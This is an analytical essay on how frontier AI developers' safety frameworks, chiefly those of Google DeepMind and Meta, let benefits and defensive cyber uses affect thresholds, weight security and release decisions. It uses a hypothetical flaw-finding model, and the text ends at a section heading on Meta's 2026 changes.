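# How frontier AI safety frameworks count benefits and defensive uses

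## Safety frameworks and the points at which a benefit can count

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the harms that worry it most, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. It then sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or halt, and describes how it will test whether a model has reached them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish one.

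These companies also expect their models to bring benefits, some of which directly affect the harms the frameworks cover. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help a criminal break in or help the hospital fix the flaws first. Whoever writes a framework has to decide whether the benefit to the hospital counts when the company chooses how tightly to guard the model and whether to release it. A benefit clause is a passage that lets a benefit change a threshold, a required safeguard or a release decision. Benefits can also affect those decisions without such a clause, but their influence is then much harder to spot.

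### Where the frameworks came from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Google DeepMind followed with version 1.0 of its own framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later the UK government, which was co-hosting an AI safety summit with South Korea, published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies had signed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. According to the law firm Freshfields, each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could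 not keep the risk below those thresholds. A company may consider benefits when it sets the thresholds, but a benefit does not excuse a model that exceeds them.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies meanwhile wrote their own, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, the EU and California had begun to attach legal duties to these frameworks.

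Safety frameworks change often. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is at version 2, also from 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the oldest current text of the four, version 2 from April 2025. OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

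### One model, from threat model to release

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Ferret that reads source code, finds flaws the programmers missed, and writes programs that exploit them.

The developer starts with a threat model, which METR defines as a plausible pathway from an AI system to catastrophic harm. For example, a gang of ordinary skill might use Ferret to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs water utilities, and shut down several hundred of them in one night. A benefit can already count at this stage. If the developer assumes that the utilities also have Ferret and patched the flaw last month, the pathway will look much less plausible. The developer may then leave it off the list of threat models, and someone who reads only the finished list won't know why.

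The developer next defines the threshold. It could do so by capability, such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected infrastructure software without expert help", in which case Ferret crosses the threshold as soon as it can do this. Or it could do so by consequences, such as "raises the expected number of successful attacks on infrastructure". Someone could then argue that Ferret helps defenders more than attackers, so the expected number of successful attacks falls and Ferret hasn't crossed the threshold. If so, no further safeguards would apply. Counting a benefit probably has the largest effect in the definition of the threshold, because every later step depends on the model having crossed it.

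A threshold also needs a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose, so its size depends on what the developer compares the model against. According to METR's excerpts from their 2025 texts, OpenAI measures help with known biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. These baselines don't change when a rival releases something dangerous. If the baseline is instead whatever is currently available, it rises with every release, and the same model could cross the threshold in March and fall short of it in September.

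Then the developer evaluates the model. Whether Ferret can break into a test network is a factual question, and no benefit should change the answer. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI answered such a question about a real model. It judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The evaluation also determines what evidence will exist later. A developer that tests only attacks will have no evidence for a later claim that defenders gain. To support that claim for Ferret, the developer would have to give the model to the people who maintain real software, count the flaws they fix, and compare how quickly they fix them with how quickly testers turn the same flaws into attacks.

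If Ferret has crossed the threshold, the developer must add safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's parameters (its "weights") against theft. Refusals are hard to target in cybersecurity because attackers and maintainers make nearly the same requests. A filter strict enough to stop the gang will also stop the engineer at the water utility, so the developer may choose a looser filter to let the engineer use the model. The benefit to the engineer has then lowered the required level of safeguards for everyone, including the gang.

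Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. It can then consider benefits when deciding who gets access, while keeping its public filter strict. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on the "beneficial nature of their use-case". This approach depends on good vetting, and a small utility with no security staff may never apply.

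This solution is not possible with an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Every defender gets Ferret, including those whom no vetting scheme would have reached, but so does the gang, which can remove the refusals and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The developer also cannot recall the copies if its estimate of the benefit turns out to be wrong.

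Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. One can judge whether it is acceptable by comparing it with a fixed limit or by weighing it against the benefits. Under the second method, the same residual risk may be too high for a trivial product and tolerable for one that protects water supplies. Anthropic has used both methods. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels"; under version 3.4, it explains whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

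The release decision comes next, and a company may face it more than once. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An exception clause may apply at any of these points. If a large attack on water utilities were under way and the defenders needed Ferret immediately, with its safeguards only half finished, a clause permitting early access in an emergency would let a benefit override a requirement outright. Such a clause may be sensible, but much depends on who may declare the emergency and when it ends.

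Last, the developer can revise the framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside Anthropic on the February 2026 rewrite, notes that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had already said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A revision can change more than any single clause can, because it can alter every earlier step, and the developer may already have the finished model when it makes the revision. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

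### Three arguments for releasing Ferret

People who favour a release tend to conflate three arguments that need different evidence. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. Suppose that Ferret, with its safeguards on, would enable attacks that cause ten units of harm a year.

The net-benefit argument is that Ferret's forty units of good, from cheaper and more reliable software for example, outweigh its ten units of harm. This comparison is a problem because the good is spread in small amounts over many people, while the harm may come all at once to a town left without water. Developers write frameworks for catastrophic risk because they think that kind of harm deserves separate treatment.

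According to the defender argument, ten units of harm is an overestimate. Defensive use is the use of a model to prevent or limit harm, and if utilities with Ferret patch enough flaws to prevent seven units, the true figure is three. Because this claim is about the harm itself, it can be relevant even under a framework that ignores all other benefits. But it is an empirical claim and could be wrong. After a flaw is found, somebody must write the patch and thousands of utilities must install it, whereas the gang needs only one utility that hasn't. The amount of harm prevented may well differ between a cloud company that updates its servers within hours and a water utility that updates every few years.

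A developer making the marginal-risk argument claims that its release adds little harm, not that it benefits anyone. For Ferret, the argument is that a rival already sells a model nearly as good, attackers could do nine of the ten units of harm with that model, and so releasing Ferret adds only one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the defender argument that the same AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious AI. He separately discusses whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, and thinks people frame that question badly because developers can change the size of the risks by how they build.

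Developers tend to make accounting errors when they combine the arguments. If attackers can get nine-tenths of Ferret's help from the rival's model, defenders presumably can too, so the harm that Ferret prevents falls from seven units to 0.7. Ferret then adds one unit of harm and prevents 0.7, for a net increase of 0.3 units. A developer that subtracts the full seven units from the one, and announces that Ferret makes the world six units safer, has accounted for the rival's model when counting the added harm but not when counting the protection.

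A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can use it. If ten developers each add one unit of risk, together they add ten, yet none would find a problem in its own analysis. Anthropic partly guards against this in version 3.4 by committing to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is small. It also defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a rival's model is unavoidable only if nothing the developer does, including restraining itself, would affect what the rival sells.

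A developer may reply that the world is safer when careful companies lead. Amodei holds a similar view. He thinks a company with good practices leads others to improve theirs, and has more influence when it is ahead, though he grants that being ahead also speeds up the field. The developer's reply is a claim about benefit, and the fact that a rival sells a similar model is not evidence for it.

### Explicit, bounded, checkable

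Three tests help in judging how a developer weighs benefits under a safety framework. A clause can pass all three and still lead to a bad decision, but the tests give people a chance to anticipate that decision and challenge it.

A framework's weighing of benefits is explicit if the text states that benefits count, which benefits, and at which decision. This invented clause is explicit: *When we decide whether to release a model above the cyber threshold, we count the flaws that defenders could find and patch with it.* Another invented clause, *Before release we take a holistic view of all relevant considerations*, is not explicit because it leaves unclear whether benefits are among the considerations, and two employees could apply it in opposite ways without either breaking it. If a framework sets a hard ceiling and doesn't mention benefits, they may simply not count, which is the stricter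 rule. The worry is that a company will leave benefits out of the text but still count them when it makes the decision.

A weighing of benefits against risks is bounded if it limits what benefits can excuse. For example, a bounded rule might let value to defenders justify release only while residual risk is moderate or lower. A rule that calls for release whenever a model's value to defenders outweighs the expected harm from attackers is explicit but unbounded, because a large enough estimate of that value excuses any amount of harm, and the developer makes the estimate. Besides setting a maximum risk level, a developer could limit the exception for defensive value to vetted users or have it expire after ninety days.

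An outsider can check a developer's weighing of benefits and harms only if it is written down with its evidence. A framework would meet this standard if it said, "Before release we publish our estimates of harm and benefit, the tests behind them, and the findings of an outside reviewer who saw the full version." A framework that said only "Our leadership weighs benefits against risks and keeps a record of its conclusion" would not, because an outsider can't test a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

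In practice, this test can be met to varying degrees. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its current models, along with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could make that objection because it had access to more of Anthropic's reasoning and data than the public did. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions to METR's companion study of Anthropic's research pace make the study harder for others to check. He defended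 the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Claims about defensive use face a similar difficulty. Ferret's developer cannot publish the flaws that defenders found until the patches are out, because the gang could exploit them. The developer can publish the number of flaws immediately and the details on a fixed later date, so outsiders know when they can check the claim.

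## Google DeepMind: open weights and automated cyber-defence

Google DeepMind's framework has one clause that explicitly weighs a benefit against risk. Under that clause, a model's weights no longer need the recommended level of security if the company judges that publishing them would do more good than harm. The framework also covers two benefits less directly, the innovation that strict security would slow down and the defences that people might build with AI.

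### The two conditions for accepting a risk

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. The current version, 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

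The misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model that has reached no threshold counts as acceptable to develop and deploy. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, two conditions apply.

Before Google DeepMind deploys a model outside the company, safeguards must have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. This condition does not apply to internal use. Google DeepMind lists four considerations for judging whether the risk is acceptable: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what capabilities and safeguards other public models have, and how frequent and severe related incidents have been. The list does not include the model's benefits.

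The security condition covers theft and tampering, and it also applies during development. A model meets it if its weights have the recommended level of security. Google DeepMind can also judge the existing security adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches that of similar models, or because "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Some exemption for open releases is necessary. A strict security rule would stop Google from ever publishing the weights of a model past a threshold, even one that added no danger, because weights that anyone can download can't be secured. But Google DeepMind could have written the exemption without mentioning benefits, by waiving the security condition for any open release that meets the deployment condition. Instead, it chose a comparison of benefits and risks, and did not specify which benefits count or how to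 measure them.

### Testing the conditions on an open release

Suppose Google built Ferret, the flaw-finding model from the earlier example, and Ferret reached the cyber threshold. Thousands of small water utilities would use a free copy to repair their software. Google judges that this benefit outweighs the risks, so Ferret meets the security condition. But Google DeepMind defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, which includes publishing the weights, so Ferret still has to meet the deployment condition.

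It would have trouble doing so. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards, and releasing weights is also the widest possible deployment. A low rate of past misuse might help a little, but misuse of monitored services is poor evidence of what people will do without monitoring. The best remaining argument is that another company has already published a model as capable as Ferret, so a second adds little risk.

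Read strictly, the open-weight clause is much narrower than its wording suggests. It excuses Google from guarding the weights, but doesn't let Google count the benefit to the utilities when judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google could hardly satisfy its own rule if it were the first company to publish a model with Ferret's abilities, but it might if another company had already published one. An open release by Meta, which has often published its models' weights, could therefore make a later release by Google easier to justify.

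A looser reading is possible, because Google DeepMind introduces its four considerations with "such as" and may add others. It is also hard to imagine a committee finding that a release's benefits outweigh its risks and then blocking it because the risks are unacceptable, as the strict reading requires whenever both are large. In practice, the finding on benefits would probably determine whether both conditions are met.

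The clause has no upper limit of its own, and it also applies to the thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the highest of these when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. Google DeepMind recommends its strongest security for such a model, but the clause lets it set that recommendation aside because of the model's benefits. The deployment condition is somewhat stricter for these thresholds, because its listed considerations don't include what other companies have released. The only limit on what benefits can excuse therefore comes from the deployment condition, and depends on what Google DeepMind means by "acceptable".

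The clause could also take effect too early. If Google decided in March to publish Ferret's weights in September, it could cite the benefits of the planned release to justify protecting them only lightly until then. A thief who took the weights in June would have a model that no one had yet cleared for deployment. Google DeepMind could close this gap by applying the clause only once the weights are published.

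### Security levels and the hope of automated defence

Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND, a research organisation that wrote a framework for protecting model weights. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level without committing to the specific measures RAND describes.

Google DeepMind added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen the data centres.

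The recommended levels, with the reasons that Google DeepMind gives for them, are as follows.

| Threshold | Level | Prospects for defence | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Defences against certain threats are hard to build | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft | States may want the model, but higher security would cost innovation |
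| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Social defences are viable, and harm develops more slowly | Costly security would hold back innovation |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | A theft could weaken society's ability to adapt | The weights matter less than the larger systems that use them |
| Automating AI research | 4 | There may be no effective defence | Exceptional security is worth a substantial cost to innovation |

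Google DeepMind argues that if someone stole a model that could help with cyberattacks, defenders could use AI to find and repair security flaws, and society could adapt in other ways. It concludes that security above level 2+ is "likely not warranted", given how much it would slow innovation.

This argument is a forecast. Google DeepMind refers only to the "potential" for automated defence, and doesn't estimate how quickly defenders would act or how much harm they would prevent. A skilled thief could also steal the model without being detected. Defenders could still be patching for other reasons, but they wouldn't know that an attacker now had an unrestricted copy of Google's model.

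Theft gives the defenders nothing, either. If Google already offers them the model, they can use it whether or not someone steals a copy, and the thief gains a version without refusals or monitoring. Good defences make the theft less harmful, but it is still a net loss. Google DeepMind (2025) blurred this distinction in version 2.0 by calling the net harm from theft "relatively ambiguous". It would be ambiguous only if the theft gave the model to defenders who would otherwise have gone without it.

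The choice of level is also odd. Google DeepMind names well-resourced states as the likely thieves of a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but level 2+ adds protection against non-state attackers. In effect, Google DeepMind accepts that a state might steal the model and relies on defenders to limit the damage.

Google DeepMind also stops at level 2+ for CBRN weapons, which makes the role of defence harder to understand. If good prospects for defence are a reason to stop at 2+ for cyberattacks, poor prospects should raise the level for biological weapons. Google DeepMind justifies 2+ for CBRN weapons by arguing that an amateur who wants help with a pathogen probably couldn't steal the weights from Google. But a skilled criminal group could steal them and post them online for amateurs to use, and Google DeepMind itself mentions the danger of a leak just before it makes this argument.

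Combining the chance of theft with the harm that would follow is reasonable in principle. A model facing strong thieves could need the same security as one facing weak thieves if there were better defences against the resulting harm. But Google DeepMind doesn't quantify these factors, so an outsider can't work out why they should lead to a security level of 2+.

The argument about defence may also not have determined the level at all. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended level 2 for cyberattacks, and the company justified stopping there with the same sentence about automated defence. In April 2026 it raised the level to 2+ and kept the sentence. The higher level is an improvement, but the sentence can't explain the choice between 2 and 2+ because the company used it for both. Google DeepMind said it raised the level to protect against insiders and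 attackers outside governments.

The "social defenses" against manipulation are different because they may not require AI. People can learn to recognise a manipulative campaign, especially if it is slow enough to give them time. This argument is about how much harm a stolen model would cause, and only the remark about innovation describes a benefit. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

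Defensive use could also affect whether a model reaches the cyber threshold. The threshold requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Defenders would also lack generative AI in that world, so an assessor might subtract the attacks that defenders could prevent with the model. Version 2.0 gave less basis for this subtraction, because its equivalent threshold was a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources an attacker needs. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind still based its description of cyber risk modelling on how far the model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. That method is more cautious because it measures help to attackers without subtracting help to defenders, but the current definition doesn't require it.

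### Innovation and other companies' safeguards

Google DeepMind adds a general note to its rules for accepting risk, saying that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This may mean only that small risks need light safeguards, which helps innovation because Google doesn't burden harmless models. Or it may mean that a safeguard can hinder innovation too much to be justified, even when the risk calls for it.

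The word "thus" supports the milder meaning, since it presents the balance as a result of matching safeguards to risks. But the note applies to the central judgement in the deployment condition, which is whether a safeguard has reduced risk enough. An employee who preferred the stronger meaning could cite the note to count a benefit that isn't among the four listed considerations. "Innovation" could cover anything from a new drug to a more profitable chatbot, and the note sets no limit on how much risk either could justify.

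Other companies' weak safeguards can also help Google DeepMind justify releasing a model or securing it less strictly. If a rival's public model is equally capable and easier to misuse, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may judge its security adequate because similar models have the same level of security, and it may lower a recommended security level if comparable public models have weaker protection. These arguments are about marginal risk and do not depend on the model having any benefits.

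Google DeepMind decides whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. It can then compare the model with its rivals to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. A rival's release therefore can't stop Google's model from crossing the cyber threshold, but it can make Google more willing to accept the risk. The fixed baseline is still useful because a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case before external deployment. A safety case is an argument, which can be assessed, that safeguards have reduced the severe risks enough.

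In the earlier version 2.0, Google DeepMind allowed lower security if a model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The comparison provided some evidence of safety, because people had used those models without known disaster. Version 3.0 replaced this qualification with a reference to public models that have weaker security, and version 3.1 kept the change, so the comparison no longer requires a record of safe use.

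Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the company's attention to rivals by calling security a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's precautions lose much of their value if others don't take them. Strong protection for Google's model does achieve little if a thief can take an equally capable one from a competitor, but it achieves a lot while Google's model is the most capable of its kind. And if every company bases its security on what the others do, none has a reason to improve first.

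### How the clauses changed

In version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind considered benefits in decisions about deployment but not security. It observed that dangerous capabilities "may have closely associated positive capabilities" and that misuse can be hard to distinguish from beneficial use, so it planned to tailor safeguards to each case (Google DeepMind, 2024). It also said it was crucial to balance reducing risks with "fostering access and innovation", but the framework had no clause on open releases.

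Under version 1.0, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps to ensure that the model didn't cross a critical level unprotected. Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced this fairly firm commitment with a statement that a response plan "may" involve a hold. It also introduced the open-weight clause, as an example of why the company might adjust its recommended security, and dropped the remark about positive capabilities.

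Version 3.0, from September 2025, moved the open-weight clause into the rules for accepting risk. It dropped the sentence about a hold but still required a governance function to approve the safety case before any external deployment of a model past a critical level. Under the rules, a risk was acceptable "if, for example," the deployment and security conditions held, so the company could also accept it on other grounds, including benefits the framework didn't mention.

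Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" in version 3.1, and the strict reading of the deployment condition depends on that deletion. Under version 3.0, the company could have released Ferret's weights without meeting the condition and still claimed to have followed its rules. Version 3.1 also extended the open-weight clause to the new tracked levels, where the potential harm is smaller and a comparison with benefits is easier to defend.

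Google DeepMind has publicly explained some of these changes. In a February 2025 post, it argued that tiered security strikes the right balance between reducing risk and encouraging access and innovation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the company sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Neither post discusses the open-weight clause. In July 2026, version 3.1 was the last one listed on Google DeepMind's website, and Google's October report on its newest model still uses the tracked levels that 3.1 introduced.

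### Who makes the comparison

Version 3.1 doesn't specify who at Google decides whether the benefits of an open release outweigh its risks. Its governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. Elsewhere Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, which would also review how the company applied the framework.

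*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security but calls the governance section thin. Its author wants to know who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the limited role of outsiders, since Google DeepMind promises to involve external experts only "as needed" and doesn't explain what information they would receive.

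These gaps affect the open-weight clause more than most of the framework. A model at a critical level must have a safety case, which is an argument about risk. Google DeepMind doesn't require anyone to write down the benefits of an open release or how it compared them with the harm. It aims to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but if it has concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks, it may not think it has anything to report.

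The clause therefore specifies that benefits count and at which decision, but not which benefits. It is bounded only if Google applies the deployment condition strictly, and outsiders could not check this unless Google chose to publish its reasoning.

### Google's models near the cyber threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that a Google model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but had reached neither of the two critical levels for cyberattacks then in force. Google had tested the model's skill at reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection, as well as its performance in hacking competitions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in its entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold.

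These are tests of attacking skill, so they can't support the forecast about defenders on which Google DeepMind bases its recommended security.

Google faced a harder decision with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages. In a passage the review quotes, Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, as well as the tracked level for stealth. The word "approaching" is awkward because a model near a critical level needs a response plan, while one that has reached it needs a safety case.

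Google at first withheld Argon from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. It gave access to a group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google also planned to give those defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan would get access next, after Google strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

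The Fairwind Program is a form of trusted access, which version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework permits without counting its benefits. Google DeepMind regards small, private deployments as less risky than public ones, and it lists user verification among its safeguards. It may skip the full capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers if the responsible body judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Google's report accordingly describes the program in its chapter on safety mitigations, alongside filters and monitoring.

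Google must have removed Argon's guardrails partly because defenders can do more without them, since keeping them on would have been even safer with the same users. The benefit therefore determined which of several acceptable options Google chose. This seems a reasonable way to combine a risk limit with defensive use, but it works only if Google sets the limit first, and version 3.1 doesn't define the acceptable level of risk in advance.

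The deployment condition for misuse doesn't apply to internal use, so Google can give its own staff the unguarded version without meeting it. But Google DeepMind lists building internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk internal use, and at the tracked level for stealth it requires the residual risk from such use to be acceptable. If Argon has reached that level, the defensive work for which the unguarded version is most useful inside Google may also need the closest supervision.

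Google has offered some evidence of the benefit by announcing that Argon found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. Earlier frontier models had missed the flaw, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* also noted. This is a good example of defensive use, but Help Net Security pointed out that Google had neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it. Google could have disclosed whether a patch existed without naming the software, and that would have helped show whether hospitals had benefited from the discovery.

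The test results are similarly hard to interpret. Argon tied for first on a public benchmark for repairing security flaws, with a score of 68%. Google's evidence that it is good at discovering flaws came from internal tests. In one, run by the security company Wiz, Argon probed live web systems without seeing their source code, and did better than an earlier Google model at mapping points of attack, finding flaws and proving they were real. Attackers need those skills as much as defenders do. Neither result measures how much faster defenders patch real systems with Argon than attackers exploit them.

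thezvi found many of the report's scores difficult to interpret and objected to the growing use of "holistic" assessments, in which a developer runs many tests and then decides how the overall picture looks. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails in one that only wants to appear safe. The practical decisions of the leading developers had so far seemed reasonable to him, but none of the companies would commit itself to anything. For Argon, Google chose a cautious first release under rules that would have allowed it considerable freedom to choose otherwise.

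## Meta: benefits in the 2025 and 2026 frameworks

Google DeepMind names benefits as a reason to accept a risk only when it publishes a model's weights. Meta went much further in its first framework, version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework. Meta (2025) promised to "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release any model below its highest threshold. In April 2026, Meta deleted that sentence but kept the section meant to explain it, so it is harder to tell whether a benefit can still affect a release.

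### The 2025 clause and the section behind it

Meta starts by listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to amateurs. It then describes threat scenarios, which are ways somebody could use a model to cause one. Its thresholds depend on how much a model would help with a scenario. In version 1.1, Meta rated a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk. It rated a model high if it gave significant uplift without enabling any scenario, and moderate if it gave less.

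Meta referred readers to section 4.4 for details of how it would weigh benefits, but the copy of version 1.1 in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has no such section. Meta must have meant section 4.3, "Benefits assessment", which is about 300 words long.

The benefits Meta mentions there are scientific research, revenue and productivity, but not defence against cyberattacks. Most of the section explains why benefits are hard to measure. They emerge gradually and on a different schedule from the risks, and it is difficult to quantify the value of a piece of research or to separate a model's contribution from other inputs. Even when there is a dollar figure, someone has to judge how much it matters to society. Meta concludes that it should consider benefits anyway, partly because doing so pushes it towards safeguards that reduce a risk while keeping the model useful.

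All of this is sensible, but Meta doesn't specify who estimates the benefits, what evidence they need, or how large a benefit must be to justify a given risk. Two employees could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both cite section 4.3. The remark about safeguards is the most useful part, because choosing the adequate safeguard that burdens users least doesn't require weighing deaths against productivity.

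Meta nevertheless presented weighing benefits as a feature of its approach. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, it said that the potential to benefit society was the primary reason for developing the technology and that the framework took those benefits into account.

### Could a benefit release a high-risk model?

The clause applied only below the critical level, but that included the high level, which Meta's table labelled "Do not release". If Meta had built Ferret, the invented flaw-finding model, and it gave attackers significant uplift, then under the clause, Meta's leaders would have considered the water utilities when deciding how to release it, but according to the table they could not release it at all.

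The natural way to reconcile the two is to give the table priority. Benefits could then influence how Meta developed Ferret internally and which safeguards it used to bring the risk down to moderate, but they could not justify releasing it before the risk was moderate. On this reading, the clause loosened very little. Meta could release moderate-risk models anyway, so weighing benefits could only have given it a reason to hold back a moderate-risk model with few benefits.

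The framework could be read somewhat more permissively, because the line between high and moderate was a matter of judgement. Meta admitted in a footnote that evaluators couldn't yet put definitive numbers on uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers in the same governance process that approved releases. If they thought Ferret was valuable, they had a motive to find its uplift insignificant, and an outsider would have seen only the resulting "moderate" rating.

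A critical rating could also change. When a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and reassess the model, which might then be rated high. This procedure does not involve benefits, but it could make the weighing clause apply to the model.

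### Defenders inside the threshold

Defensive use could also matter at an earlier point in version 1.1, though Meta didn't describe it as a benefit there. One of the cyber outcomes, Cyber 2, was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them", so it depends partly on how quickly defenders work.

Ferret might find a flaw in a water utility's control software in two days, where human experts would have needed a month. If the company that makes the software also has Ferret, it can find the flaw just as quickly, perhaps before the software ships. Attackers would then no longer find the flaw first, so the outcome wouldn't occur as Meta defined it, and Ferret may fall below the critical threshold while remaining just as skilled at attacking. The word "can" makes this even easier, because an assessor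 might decide it is enough that the supplier could have patched the flaw in time, even if a utility ignores the update for three years and remains exposed.

Meta's criteria for including an outcome could have a similar effect. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate in its effects or inevitable because no feasible remedy existed. Better defence can provide a remedy. Large-scale fraud, another of Meta's cyber outcomes, builds up over time, so it might no longer qualify if banks learned to trace and return the stolen money. A power cut would still qualify even if crews could repair it quickly, because its effects are immediate.

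The remaining criterion was that an outcome be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved with existing tools and resources, including earlier AI models, at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of attacker. Stronger defences would make more outcomes net new, because existing tools would stop working against them. Each new model on the market would make fewer outcomes net new, so Meta could have shortened its own list of dangers by releasing models.

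Meta explicitly allowed outcomes that no longer met the criteria to be removed, along with the tests and safeguards they triggered. That can be right if defenders patch flaws before attackers exploit them. But Meta didn't commit to measuring how quickly defenders patch, and the capability it listed for Cyber 2 was the ability to find and exploit flaws in real code.

The reasoning can also become circular. If the defence relies on defenders having Ferret, then Ferret is safe to release only because Meta will release it. That could work if defenders got it some months early, but an open-weight release gives it to attackers on the same day.

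### What Meta changed in April 2026

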